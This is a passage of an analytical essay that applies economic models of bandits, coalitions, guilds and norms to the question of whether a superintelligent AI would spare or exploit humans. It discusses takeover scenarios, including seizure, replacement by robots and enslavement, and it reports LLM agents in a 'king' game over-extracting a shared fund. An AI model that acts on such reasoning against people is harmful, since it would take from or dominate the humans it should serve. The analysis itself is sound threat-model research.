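*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson 2026) applies this reasoning to a machine far more capable than any human. The machine gives no weight to human welfare, and it needs zinc that humans have to make paperclips. Thompson first considers a machine that pays for the zinc because a government would punish it for stealing. This case does not apply to a top agent, because the government is an external enforcer. He then supposes that nobody can punish the machine.

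Several equally strong machines might each control their own territory. Each machine can steal all the zinc in its territory or skim, taking only some of it. If it ever steals everything, people permanently move some of their production to a rival's territory. Suppose skimming brings in 8 a year, while stealing everything brings in 10 the first year and, because some production has moved, 3 a year after that. By the formula for the baron, the machine will skim if its discount factor is at least 2 / 7, or about 0.29. If moving is so difficult that the machine would still get 7.5 a year after stealing everything, the threshold is 0.8.

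People will leave only if the rival would take less. Thompson suggests that the rival might want less zinc, be more benevolent, or be better at stealing. But a benevolent rival already cares about people, and the argument was supposed to work without assuming such concern. And if the rival takes 70 per cent of what people produce, the local machine can take nearly 70 per cent without losing anyone. The machines could also collude, as Thompson accepts, and then people would gain nothing by moving.

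The definition of a top agent allows for more than one. Two fortresses may both be safe from everyone, including each other, and peasants may still be able to choose between them. The risk that people will leave can therefore restrain even a top agent, unless it controls everywhere they could go.

### The bandit who stays

The economist Mancur Olson compared two kinds of bandit in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, because the next bandit will take whatever he leaves. A stationary bandit controls a territory and expects to rob the same people again next year. He does better by taking a regular share as a tax and leaving them enough that they still have reason to produce.

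To see how this works, suppose people would produce 100 sacks of grain if he took nothing, and 100(1 − t) if he took a fraction t of the crop. His income is

100t(1 − t),

which is highest when t is one half. The people then grow 50 sacks and keep 25 of them. He may even spend some of his income on them. Since half of any extra grain will be his, he gains by paying the equivalent of 1 sack to dig an irrigation ditch if it adds more than 2 sacks to the harvest.

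Thompson next puts a machine in the stationary bandit's position. It has no rivals, and people have nowhere to go. Suppose it can get 10 by seizing everything now, or 6 a year by taxing. If it seizes everything, people produce much less, and it can take only 2 a year afterwards. With a discount factor of δ, taxing forever is worth 6 / (1 − δ) and seizing everything is worth 10 + 2δ / (1 − δ), so the machine taxes if δ is at least (10 − 6) / (10 − 2), or 0.5. If δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 60 and seizing everything only 28.

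This argument is stronger than the one from flight. Nobody works hard for a crop they expect to lose, so production falls without the people having to organise a strike, find a kinder ruler or carry out a threat. The machine therefore has a reason to limit what it takes even if it is the only top agent in the world.

The stronger agent might also have a reason to limit its own power. Thompson points out that rulers sometimes accepted restrictions so that their subjects would invest more, and suggests that a machine might fix its taxes for the same purpose. But a farmer who plants walnut trees waits years for a crop, and the ruler could raise the tax once the trees have grown. If nobody can enforce the limit, the farmer must rely on the ruler's interest in what people will plant next, so the ruler's discount factor still has to be high enough to make keeping the tax fixed worthwhile.

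Thompson thinks a machine with backups would be patient, because it has no natural lifespan and so nearly all its existence is in the future. He warns against designing AIs to care only about the short term, since a powerful one would then be more likely to seize everything. This is correct within the model, but the model assumes that the machine always earns less after seizing everything than by taxing.

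### When the strong agent can replace the weak

Suppose the machine can seize everything and then run the mines with robots. It earns 10 in the first year and 7 in every later year, whereas taxing people earns it 6 every year. Seizing everything is now worth 10 + 7δ / (1 − δ), which is more than the 6 / (1 − δ) from taxing for every discount factor δ between 0 and 1, so the machine never taxes.

One might reply that robots are expensive. If they cost 20 to build, the machine has to compare three plans:

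| Discount factor | Tax people | Seize everything | Seize everything and build robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.6 | 10.9 | −7 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 28 | 53 |
| 0.98 | 300 | 108 | 333 |

An impatient machine seizes everything, and a moderately patient one taxes. A very patient machine, with a discount factor above about 0.94, builds the robots because it is willing to wait for the return on that investment. A long life therefore makes the machine more dangerous in this version, although it made the machine safer in Thompson's.

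Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three things: people cannot punish the machine, they have nowhere to go, and the machine is short-sighted. With the robots, the machine does not have to be short-sighted, because even a patient ruler may get rid of his subjects if he would earn more without them. Olson did not have to worry much about this, because the rulers he studied needed people to grow food and pay taxes.

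### Comparative advantage

Thompson thinks the machine would go on needing people because, even if it is better than they are at making zinc, its time might be better spent on things only it can do, such as interstellar engineering. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which economists use to explain why a country can gain from trade with another that is worse at producing everything.

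Suppose the machine can produce 100 designs or 50 kilos of zinc in a day, while a miner can produce 1 design or 5 kilos of zinc. The machine gives up 2 designs for each kilo of zinc it makes, and the miner gives up only a fifth of a design. If the machine trades 5 designs for the miner's 5 kilos, it gives up 5 designs instead of the 10 it would lose by making the zinc itself. The miner gets 5 designs instead of the 1 he could have produced. Both gain from the trade, although the machine is far better at both jobs.

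But the miner also uses land and electricity. Suppose the machine could use them to produce 12 more designs a day. His zinc saves it 5 designs if it pays him and 10 if it takes the zinc for nothing, so either way it does better without him. Comparative advantage gives the machine a reason to trade with the miner instead of leaving him alone, but not a reason to trade with him instead of taking his land.

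Yudkowsky made this reply in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He argued that the principle did not protect horses from the glue factory once people had cars, or ensure that Europeans would gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land. He added that it does not imply people could use the sunlight falling on the Earth to make anything a superintelligence would value more than what the superintelligence could make with the same sunlight.

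This means that comparative advantage does not guarantee that a strong agent will keep trading with weaker ones. Whether it would replace them depends on how easily it can build substitutes and on what it wants. For example, if the strongest agent collected folk songs and insisted on human singers, it would have to keep some people alive to sing them.

Stronger and weaker agents might also never trade. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) presents a model in which, if some agents are much more powerful than others, the less capable ones do not buy what the powerful ones sell, and so gain nothing from them economically. The miner in the example gained only because he wanted the machine's designs.

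### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last case, the machine deals with these people only once, perhaps because another machine may get their zinc next time, so it has no reason to leave them anything. But nobody has mined the zinc yet, so the machine cannot steal it.

This idea comes from the economist Peter Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007), which is about late precolonial west central Africa. Travelling traders there were often strong enough to rob the communities they visited. Those communities kept little worth stealing and took payment in advance for goods they had not yet produced.

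In Thompson's version, people mine only as much zinc as they need themselves. The machine can steal this small amount, ignore them, or pay now for zinc that they will mine later. Suppose these options are worth 1, 3 and 5 to the machine, but it has to wait for the 5. If it discounts the delayed value by a factor δ, it pays when 5δ ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 0.6. The people then deliver the zinc, because otherwise the machine would take what little they have.

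People paid in advance do as well as they possibly can by Thompson's own ranking of the outcomes, although he presents their case as the bleakest. They do better than taxed people because they can refuse to produce a surplus, while taxed people have no choices in the model. But if people paid in advance can refuse, it is not clear why taxed people could not also refuse and demand better terms. And if a machine can force taxed people to work, it can presumably force people paid in advance to work too.

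The machine might threaten to burn down the village unless people dig. Burning the village would not produce any zinc, but people do carry out threats that gain them nothing. *Peer effects on compliance with extortive requests* describes an earlier experiment in which one player could demand money from another and punish a refusal. In theory, the first player should never punish, so the second should always refuse. But the first players punished more often and more severely as they gained experience, and most of the second players paid.

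The payment must also be something the machine cannot take back. Bread is fairly safe once people have eaten it, but if the machine pays in tools, it could take them back when it collects the zinc. The machine must also not want the land the people live on, because it could take that whether or not they work.

### The rational slave-owner

Thompson considers whether the machine might enslave people, and accepts that his argument about taxes applies equally well to that case. The machine would then be a rational slave-owner and would leave people enough to stay productive.

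This is much better than extermination, but it is still only restraint. The owner will feed a miner who digs better on a full stomach. But if the miner wants to leave, or spend his mornings learning the violin, the owner has no reason to let him. When the miner grows too old to dig, the owner has no reason to feed him either, unless the younger miners work harder because they expect the same treatment when they are old.

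## Coalitions of weaker agents

A slave-owner can ignore what any one miner wants, but he has a problem if all the miners stop work together. Hobbes thought the weakest man was dangerous partly because he could join forces with others. The jungle model leaves this out, since every agent in it faces its stronger neighbours alone. Where weaker agents can combine, an agent must be stronger than all of them together to do as it likes.

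But the members of an alliance can also turn on each other. Once two weak agents have defeated a strong one, the stronger of the two may have no further use for its partner. A weak agent that foresees this might refuse to join.

### Which groups hold together

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin worked out which alliances survive this danger in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In the simplest version of their model, each agent has a fixed amount of power, and a group's power is the sum of its members' power. Any group with more than half of the total can expel everyone else and divide a fixed stock of resources among its members in proportion to their power. Nobody can make a binding promise, so the winners may later expel some of their own members.

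In this model, a group is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller self-enforcing group with more than half of the whole group's power. A single agent is self-enforcing because there is nobody to expel. A pair is self-enforcing only if the two agents have exactly equal power, because otherwise the stronger one can expel the weaker.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal have powers of 3, 4 and 5, so any two of them could expel the third. Ann will not help Ben expel Cal, because Ben would then expel her. Neither Ann nor Ben will help Cal expel the other, because Cal would then expel the one who helped. All three therefore survive, and Ann keeps a quarter of the resources although she is the weakest.

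Now Dan arrives with a power of 6. Ann, Ben and Cal hold 12 of the 18 units of power and already know that their group is self-enforcing, so they expel Dan. Ann, Ben and Dan could also have formed a self-enforcing group, but Ann would have received 3/13 of the resources instead of 3/12. Each member gets the largest share in the self-enforcing winning group with the least total power.

Dan's fate depends on his power in an odd way:

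| Dan's power | Who remains | Dan's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Ann, Ben and Cal | nothing |
| 2 | Dan, Ann and Ben | 2/9 |
| 6 | Ann, Ben and Cal | nothing |
| 11 | Ann, Ben and Cal | nothing |
| 13 | Dan | everything |

With a power of 11, Dan is more than twice as strong as anyone else but gets nothing. He would do better with a power of 2, so if he could not become stronger, he would have a reason to disarm. But if he could increase his power from 11 to 13, he would get everything, which gives him a very good reason to try.

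### More than half of the power

If Cal's power is 8 instead of 5, Ann and Ben have only 7 between them, so Cal expels both and rules alone. In this model, coalitions can restrain any agent that has less than half of the total power, but not one that has more. The strongest agent therefore has to take the others into account only while it is below that share, which is the reverse of the threshold claim.

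Acemoglu and his co-authors also consider cases where expelling someone takes more than a simple majority of the power. If it took 60 per cent, Cal would need 9 out of 15 and would fall short. He could expel Ann with Ben's help, or Ben with Ann's, but he would then be strong enough to expel his helper too, so neither would help him and all three would survive. Castles might raise the threshold in this way by making defence easier than attack. But if the 60 per cent is only a rule, somebody has to hold Cal to it, and he is stronger than the other two together.

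The model also holds power fixed. Suppose instead that Cal has a power of 5 this year and everyone knows he will have 8 next year. Ben would like to expel him now, but needs Ann's help. Ann knows that Ben would expel her next, so she would lose this year's share and gain nothing by helping him. She does better to wait, and next year Cal expels them both. A coalition strong enough to stop a growing agent may therefore fail to do so, even when every member foresees this outcome.

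Even while the protection works, it only restrains Cal. He leaves Ann her quarter because he cannot safely take it, and he has no reason to care what she does with it.

### A ruler facing two groups

Many rulers are much weaker than their subjects would be acting together, but it is hard for each subject to know whether the others will act. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) models this as a coordination problem among citizens whose interests differ.

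Suppose a ruler has two groups of subjects, townspeople and farmers, and each group has 8 a year. He takes 3 from the townspeople. Resisting costs a group 1 and works only if both groups resist. If it works, the ruler falls and the townspeople keep their 3. The townspeople end up with 5 if they give in, 4 if they resist alone, and 7 if the farmers join them. But the farmers have 8 if they stay home and 7 if they join, so they stay home. The ruler can make sure of this by giving them 1 of the 3 he has taken.

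The farmers might think differently if they expect to be next. Suppose that if they stay at home now, the townspeople will never help them, and the ruler will take 3 from them in every later year. Joining costs the farmers 2 this year, counting the lost bribe, and saves them 3 a year afterwards. With a discount factor of δ, it is worthwhile when

2 ≤ 3δ / (1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least 0.4. If both groups are this patient, each can defend the other, and a ruler who knows it will rob neither.

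Unfortunately, a second arrangement is just as stable. Every year, the ruler robs the townspeople and pays the farmers. The farmers have no reason to resist, and the townspeople know they would be resisting alone. Patience does not determine which arrangement a country ends up with.

The better arrangement also requires the two groups to agree on what counts as a violation. If the ruler calls the 3 a harbour tax, the farmers may think it is lawful while the townspeople consider it robbery. Each group will tend to notice its own injuries first. Weingast argues that such differences are hard to resolve without a central device, such as a constitution or a pact between leaders. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) likewise argue that collective punishment in general needs a shared scheme for deciding what is punishable.

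Weingast's main historical case is England in the 1680s. The Crown attacked the political rights of the Whigs, one of the two main parties, and the Tories went along with it. James II then turned on the Tories too, and the two parties together removed him in 1688. The Declaration of Rights that followed listed what a king must not do, which made it easier for both parties to recognise the next violation. The case fits the model well, but Weingast applied the model to events that were already known, and the arrival of a Dutch army also contributed to the king's removal.

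Agreement on the rules may still not be enough if people cannot tell whether anyone has broken them. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006) models citizens who can unseat a ruler only if enough of them rebel, but who each judge the government by private evidence, such as their own welfare. A farmer who has a bad year does not know whether his neighbours are also angry. Regular elections help because everyone can see when a ruler cancels one.

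Rulers have an interest in keeping people uncertain. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) surveys work that explains a good deal of dictators' behaviour as attempts to survive palace coups and mass protests. For example, dictators restrict the press although this makes their own bureaucracies less efficient, and they give loyal people jobs that call for competent ones. That a ruler accepts these drawbacks is some evidence that he takes the threat of a coalition seriously. The measures also show that he can act against a coalition while it is forming.

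### Merchant guilds

Medieval rulers could seize the goods of foreign merchants or allow a mob to do so. *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) argues that guilds let merchants protect themselves by withdrawing their trade together.

A single merchant's threat to stay away does little to protect him from the ruler once a fair is busy. Suppose the ruler could seize goods worth 20 from him. When few merchants come, his future taxes might be worth 50 to the ruler, so the ruler protects him. When the fair is crowded, his future taxes might be worth only 2, because he sells much the same cloth as everyone else. The ruler then gains by robbing him, however patient the ruler is, and can do the same to the next merchant. If all the merchants would leave after one robbery, the ruler has to weigh the 20 against the value of the entire fair.

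Avner Greif's later chapter *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* explains why such a boycott tends to collapse. As merchants leave, each one who remains becomes more valuable to the ruler, who then has a good reason to treat him well. Merchants who break the boycott can therefore believe the ruler's promise of good terms. To keep the boycott from collapsing, a guild needs some power over its own members.

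In 1280 the German merchants in Bruges joined most of the other foreign merchants in moving their trade to another town, and after two years of negotiation Bruges agreed to better terms. It then kept its word to the other foreigners but ignored its agreement with the Germans, whose local organisation could not discipline German merchants elsewhere. In 1284 the German towns blockaded Norway, and when Bremen refused to take part, they shut its merchants out of all their foreign trading posts. Having shown that they could punish one of their own, the Germans boycotted Bruges by themselves from 1307 to 1309. This time Bruges respected the agreement, and trade grew for about fifty years.

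During another boycott in 1358, Bruges offered special privileges to Cologne. The German towns had threatened to permanently exclude any town that broke the boycott. Cologne turned the offer down, and Bruges came to terms in 1360.

This is good evidence, because the city and the foreign merchants were the same in 1280 and 1307 and the clearest difference was how well the Germans could act together. But other things also changed, and economists disagree about how the guilds worked. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, argue that guilds needed only to restrict their membership, not to punish members who broke a boycott. *Social Capital and Collusion* challenges the benign picture of guilds, arguing that merchants' close ties also helped them collude at others' expense.

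Greif challenges the view that guilds were simply cartels by asking why powerful rulers would have helped to set them up. He argues that rulers gained from the extra trade that security brought. This is plausible, but a ruler might equally have taken a share of a cartel's profits, and both explanations could be true.

On either account, the merchants had advantages that many weak agents lack. They could sell their goods in other towns, and their organisations were based where the ruler could not reach them. A ruler who governed the German towns as well as Bruges could have arrested the organisers before the boycott began. The merchants were also stronger than many of the people they affected. According to a chronicler whom Greif cites, the blockade of Norway caused a famine so severe that the Norwegians had to make amends for attacking one German ship. Most of the people who went hungry had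 presumably taken no part in the attack.

### Foraging bands

Coalitions against the strong are probably much older than guilds. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm collected reports of small foraging bands whose members stop anyone from dominating the rest. If a good hunter boasts, the others make fun of him. If he starts giving orders, they ignore him or move their camp away from his. In a few cases where band members could not stop a violent man any other way, they agreed to kill him, sometimes having one of his own relatives do it so that nobody would take revenge.

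Boehm calls this a reverse dominance hierarchy. In his view, people still want to dominate, but the rest of the band together dominates anyone who tries. Weapons help because even the strongest man has to sleep, and a small man can kill him with a poisoned arrow. This is Hobbes's rough equality again, and it keeps each hunter's share of the power well below half.

Boehm's evidence comes from many parts of the world, so the pattern is unlikely to be a local custom. But much of the evidence consists of remarks by visitors who were studying something else, and killings are rare enough that few anthropologists have seen one. The bands they visited in the last two centuries had often been in contact with farmers and governments, so they may not resemble earlier bands. Equality among the hunters also did not always extend to women or children, as Boehm recognises, so those who kept the strongest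 man in check could still give orders at home.

### Coalition-builders and lone power-seekers

Besides defending its members against strong agents, a coalition might also be the best way to become strong, in which case most agents near the top would be used to sharing power. In *Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), the economist Roger Myerson examines leaders who recruit followers by promising to reward them after victory. A leader who answers to nobody will be tempted to break this promise once he has won, so few people will risk much for him. Followers have more reason to believe a leader whose supporters can meet and remove him. This limit on his power therefore helps him gain power, because it lets him raise a larger army.

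Some writers on artificial intelligence expect something similar among machines. Richard Ngo, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, has proposed a theory of "coalitional agency", in which an agent is made up of smaller agents that have found a way to act together. A commenter who agreed with him argued that competition selects for agents good at building and joining coalitions more than for those that seek power on their own. In the commenter's view, coordinated defenders would detect a lone power-seeker early and destroy it, and greater intelligence should make them better at this. The commenter cited the Persian and Roman empires, which often let conquered peoples keep their religion and customs, and so gave some communities more security than they could have had on their own.

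The argument gives a reason to doubt that a ruthless lone agent would reach the top. The empires are weaker evidence for it. Rome let most provinces keep their gods because this made them cheaper to govern, and it sent in the legions when a province tried to leave. An agent that rose by sharing power also need not keep sharing it. Myerson's leader listens to his supporters because he may need them against a rival. Once no rivals remain, he is again in the position of Hobbes's Foole, who sees no reason to keep an agreement when breaking it would benefit him.

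Ngo has also suggested that weaker agents might avoid being defeated one at a time through virtues such as integrity and loyalty, which let them combine into a stronger agent that still protects their interests. He thinks these virtues would have helped the rest of the world when Europeans were colonising it, and would help humans if AIs tried to conquer them. In the example of the ruler and the two groups, farmers who valued loyalty to the townspeople at more than 2 would refuse the bribe and resist, even if they never expected to need help themselves. The ruler would then gain nothing by offering it.

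Ngo thinks a strong agent that wants to be good to weaker ones should aim to increase their power instead of their welfare. A conqueror can more easily claim to have made his subjects better off than to have empowered them, because conquest immediately takes power away from them. One commenter objected that a conqueror could promise to hand power back later, as communist dictatorships did. Ngo accepted that the test was imperfect, but thought it would still make such conquests harder to defend. This seems right when the conqueror needs people's approval, but the strongest agent can manage without it.

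Finally, Ngo proposes a contract between generations. Each generation of agents wants the next, more capable one to treat it well, and by looking after the one before, it sets an example that its successors may follow. The incentive is like that of the young miners who work harder when they see the owner feeding the old ones. But a generation that expects no stronger successors, or can prevent them, lacks this incentive to look after its predecessors. This would include a top agent that expects to stay on top.

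### Those outside the coalition

A coalition of strong agents may protect only its own members. This happened to Dan when his power was 0.5. Any two of Ann, Ben and Cal could rob the third, and their fear of each other kept all three safe, but none of them needed Dan. The commenter who expected coalition-builders to win conceded that, similarly, a superintelligence made up of many cooperating agents might respect human values no more than people respect the values of ants.

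Loyalty can make this worse. It protects a coalition from a ruler who tries to divide it, but it also makes it safer for the coalition to rob everyone else. Ann, Ben and Cal all survive because no two of them trust each other enough to expel the third. If Ann and Ben became perfectly loyal to each other, they would have 7 of the 12 units of power, and Ann would no longer have to worry about what Ben would do once Cal was gone. They would expel Cal, and Ann's share would rise from 3/12 to 3/7.

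Outsiders have some hope if there are two coalitions and neither is clearly stronger. If each coalition had a power of 12, Dan's 0.5 would decide which side won, and both would have a reason to offer him good terms. He would have to get what he was promised before the fighting ended, because afterwards the winners would have no more use for him than Ann, Ben and Cal had before.

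## Norms that limit the use of power

Dan would be safer if the winners accepted a rule against breaking promises to people they no longer need. Strong people accept many rules like this. A senior professor usually can't take the office with the best view just because she could make a junior colleague's life miserable. She has to give a reason, such as having waited longest, and a colleague may have a better one. Where such rules hold, weak agents can keep things that stronger agents want without threatening or paying anyone.

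### The civilized jungle

*Equilibrium in a civilized jungle* (Rubinstein and Yildiz, 2022) adds such norms to the jungle model, in which a stronger agent can take any weaker agent's house. In the civilized version, society accepts a fixed list of criteria, such as age, wealth or education, each of which ranks the agents. A stronger agent may take a house only if one of these criteria ranks that agent above everyone else who wants the house, not just above the present occupant.

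For each house, take the group made up of the occupant and every agent that would rather live there than where it lives now. An agent has a justification if some criterion ranks it above everyone else in the group. A civilized equilibrium is an assignment of houses in which every occupant has a justification and is stronger than anyone else in the group who has one. In symbols, if E(i) is the group for agent i's house and J(E(i)) contains the members of that group who have a justification, then

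i is the strongest agent in J(E(i)), for every agent i.

Rubinstein and Yildiz compare this to an argument in which someone objects that he is best suited by one accepted criterion. The occupant replies that she is best suited by another and is also stronger.

### The three houses again

Suppose the three agents from the original jungle want the same houses as before, and the only accepted criterion is need. Agent 3 is the neediest, then agent 2, then agent 1, which is the reverse of their order of strength.

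| Agent | Order of preference | House by strength | House by need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongest) | a, b, c | a | b |
| 2 | a, c, b | c | a |
| 3 (weakest) | c, a, b | b | c |

Agent 1 still prefers a and could easily push agent 2 out, but has no justification for doing so because agent 2 is needier. Nobody wants b or c except the agents who live there. Whenever there is only one criterion and it has no ties, the agents in effect choose in the order of that criterion, regardless of their strength.

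If society accepts strength as a criterion, agent 1, the strongest, has a justification for any house it wants, and the houses go to the same agents as in the ordinary jungle. The allocation is also the same if "I am who I am" counts as a reason. Everyone is the best at being himself, so everyone has a justification for every house, and the strongest agent wins each dispute.

A longer list of criteria doesn't always help stronger agents. Suppose the criteria are three qualifications. Agent 3 has a licence, a degree and a medal, agent 2 has a licence and a degree, and agent 1 has only a licence. In any dispute, the agent with the most qualifications has all those the others have and at least one more, so it chooses first. Strength matters only when several agents have a justification for the same house.

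Agents may pick whichever criterion suits them, appealing to wealth in one case and intelligence in another. Rubinstein and Yildiz think this is realistic when the items are similar, such as offices or lecture times. But nobody in the model can change the list of criteria. Agent 1 would gain a great deal by adding strength to it, and a strong agent in real life may have some influence over which criteria count.

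### When norms and strength conflict

Norms can also prevent the agents from ever settling on who gets which house. In one of Rubinstein and Yildiz's examples, the agents from strongest to weakest are 3, 1, 2. The two accepted criteria can be called age and need. From oldest to youngest, the agents are 1, 3, 2, and from most to least needy, they are 2, 3, 1. Agent 1 prefers the houses in the order a, b, c, agent 2 prefers b, a, c, and agent 3 prefers a, c, b.

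Suppose they start in a, b and c respectively, and that an evicted agent moves into the house the winner has left:

1. Agent 3 wants a. It is needier than agent 1, and stronger, so the two swap.
2. Agent 1 is now in c and wants b. It is older than agent 2, and stronger, so the two swap.
3. Agent 2 is now in c and wants a as well. Agent 1 is the oldest of the three and agent 2 the neediest, so agent 3 can no longer justify living in a. Agent 1 is stronger than agent 2 and takes it.
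4. Agent 3 is now in b and wants c. It is older than agent 2, and stronger, so the two swap, and everyone is back where they started.

The only other assignments put agent 2 in a, and agent 1 can then justify taking it. No assignment is stable.

The problem arises because agent 3 is the strongest but ranks only second by both criteria. Rubinstein and Yildiz define a condition, weak L-concavity, that rules this out. In effect, it requires each agent to rank above all weaker agents by some single criterion, which may differ from agent to agent. If the condition holds, the outcome of the ordinary jungle is also a civilized equilibrium, and it is efficient. If it fails and the criteria have no ties, there are almost always some preferences for which no efficient equilibrium exists. The exception is when some agent ranks directly above another in strength but below it by every criterion. This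 exception is why the single criterion of need caused no problem.

Sometimes an equilibrium exists but is inefficient. Another example has four agents, and agents 1 and 2 live in each other's favourite houses, so both would gain by swapping. But the other two agents also want the house that agent 1 would move into, and each of them beats agent 1 by one of the two criteria. Agent 1 is the strongest of the four but, unlike agent 2, cannot justify living in that house.

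This result is not very encouraging for the weak. Norms that match the order of strength let the strong keep what they would have taken anyway. Agent 3 did well under the rule of need because that rule reversed the order of strength. This is the kind of rule the strongest agent has most reason to break.

### Conventions

Rubinstein and Yildiz assume that agent 1 leaves agent 2 alone when it has no justification, but they do not explain why. One possible explanation is that norms are self-enforcing conventions. The economist Kaushik Basu argued in *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018) that a law has no force by itself and works by changing what people, including the police and judges, expect each other to do.

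Suppose a law forbids the king to take a widow's cow, and he orders his ten guards to take it anyway. Each guard gets 2 if they all obey, but −3 if he alone refuses, because the others will treat him as a mutineer. He gets 0 if they all refuse, but −5 if he alone obeys, because the others will treat him as a thief. So each guard will do what he expects the others to do. The law protects the widow if it leads the guards to expect each other to refuse, even though the king is just as greedy.

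This explanation works because the king's strength also depends on a convention. He is strong only when his guards expect each other to obey him. A giant who could carry off the cow himself would not have to worry about what anyone expected. He might still follow some conventions, such as driving on the left, because a collision would hurt him too, but he could ignore that one as well if he drove a tank.

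Ken Binmore, another economist, argued in *Natural Justice* (2005) that norms of fairness help people choose among the many self-enforcing arrangements that are possible when they deal with each other repeatedly. Since nobody outside society can enforce these norms, they must be self-enforcing too. Binmore also expected standards of fairness to adapt over time to the balance of power, until the division people considered fair was roughly the one hard bargaining would have produced. If he was right, a norm that favours weaker agents will not last long once stronger agents no longer need them.

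### Onlookers

A strong agent might also obey a norm because bystanders will punish it if it doesn't. In *Third-party punishment and social norms* (2004), Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher gave one player 100 points to share with a second player who had none. A third player, with 50 points, watched and could spend 1 point to take 3 from the first. Almost two thirds of these onlookers punished players who shared unfairly, although they gained nothing by it. This is good evidence that people will give up something of their own to defend a norm that protects somebody else, but the offenders in the experiment could not retaliate.

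Onlookers punish offenders more reliably if they also punish each other for failing to do so, a norm that the political scientist Robert Axelrod called a metanorm. In the simulations in his *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), an agent lost 2 points for punishing an offender and 9 for being punished. With a metanorm, an onlooker who expects others to notice a failure to punish will accept the loss of 2 points to avoid losing 9. Axelrod found that norms tended to collapse without a metanorm and could survive with one.

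Now suppose the offender is strong enough to retaliate and make the onlooker lose another 20. An onlooker who punishes then loses 22 in total, so it does better to do nothing and accept the penalty of 9. The others face the same choice, so they may not even impose that penalty. If the offender is a top agent, the others cannot overpower it even together. They can shun it, but this hurts only an agent that wants their company or goods.

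### Internalised rules

Many people would not steal even if nobody could ever find out, and most of them have never seriously considered it. They have internalised the rule, which means they want to follow it for its own sake. Internalisation is the only one of the three explanations that could apply to an agent that needs nobody's approval.

Some people who seem to have internalised a rule are less constrained by it than they look. Some mainly want to look good to those they respect. A ruler like this may behave well until he respects nobody or is surrounded by flatterers. Others want a good reason for whatever they do. If society accepts twenty criteria for allocating houses, someone like this can probably find one that gives him the house he wants.

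Internalising a rule also differs from caring about those it protects. A ruler who had internalised the rule of need would leave agent 3 in c even if he didn't care about agent 3 at all. If society later replaced the rule of need with a rule of age, he might evict agent 3 without guilt. And if the rules treat cows as property, someone who follows the rules carefully could still send every cow to slaughter.

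The larger problem for the threshold claim is that internalised rules depend on an agent's history. Human children learn these rules through praise and scolding from parents and neighbours, and they are presumably disposed to learn this way. A strong agent with a different history may have learned no such rules, or terrible ones. If it has internalised a good rule, the rule can bind it even at the top of the power ordering, but it did not acquire the rule by being at the top.

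### Norms among language models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studies how norms form among AI agents built on language models, which are programs that generate text. The experiment repeatedly paired 24 agents at random. In each meeting, both agents chose a letter from a list of ten, gaining points if their letters matched and losing points if they did not. The agents remembered only their last five meetings and did not know that they belonged to a larger group.

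The whole group still settled on one letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Groups of up to 200 agents did too. Some letters won more often than others, even when agents without memories showed no preference for them. When the researchers then added enough agents that always chose a different letter, everyone else switched to that letter.

The experiment shows that conventions can form among artificial agents without a leader. But every pair had equal rewards and penalties, so it did not test unequal power. There was also no conflict of interest, since no agent lost anything by adopting another's letter. A rule that stops a strong agent from taking a house is much harder to sustain. A later study, *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), argues that regular behaviour is not yet a norm, because a norm also depends on what agents expect of each other, and that experiments with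 language models have not measured these expectations.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) examines unequal power. Four copies of one model share a fund of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round, three "peasants" may take up to $30 each, and then a "king" sees what is left and may take all of it. The remainder doubles before the next round, up to $120, but the fund collapses if less than $12 remains. An agent's payoff in each round is a third of what it took plus a quarter of what everyone left in the fund.

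Five of the six models in Borah's main comparison kept the fund going in every run when all four agents had equal power. Only GPT-4o did so when there was a king. GPT-4o-mini's king took 96 per cent of what the peasants left, and the fund collapsed in the first round.

Most of these kings were also acting against their own interests, so their behaviour does not prove that power destroys norms. Suppose each peasant takes $15, leaving $75. A king who takes all of it gets 25, and the game ends. A king who takes $15 gets 5 plus a quarter of the remaining $60, or 20. The fund then recovers to $120, so he can get 20 in every round and 240 over the whole game. In a separate test, the models nearly always identified a sustainable strategy as paying more than taking the maximum at once.

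The kings who held back may not have been following a norm either. In the surviving runs that Borah shows for GPT-4o and o3, the king took little at first and a large share in the last round, as a patient but selfish agent would. The agents could not talk, punish each other or form coalitions, so they had few ways to establish a norm. Newer models might also behave differently.

Punishment by onlookers may be particularly unreliable among language-model agents. Borah cites an experiment by Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) in which reasoning models tended to avoid paying to punish others. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that low-status agents complied more often with harmful requests and that high-status agents were more persuasive, though the effects varied between models. Low-status onlookers may therefore be less likely to punish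 high-status offenders.

### Laws the strong depend on

Powerful AIs might respect human property because they need property law themselves. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that humans and AIs with conflicting goals are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does best by disabling the other. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue, so that both sides could gain more from a long series of small trades than from fighting. In a forum post about the paper, Barnett (2024) added that AIs with legal titles would have a strong interest in keeping the legal system stable.

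The argument from trade fails once AIs no longer want anything that humans produce. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AIs would still let even completely useless humans keep their property, because an AI that joined in robbing them would have to fear being robbed next.

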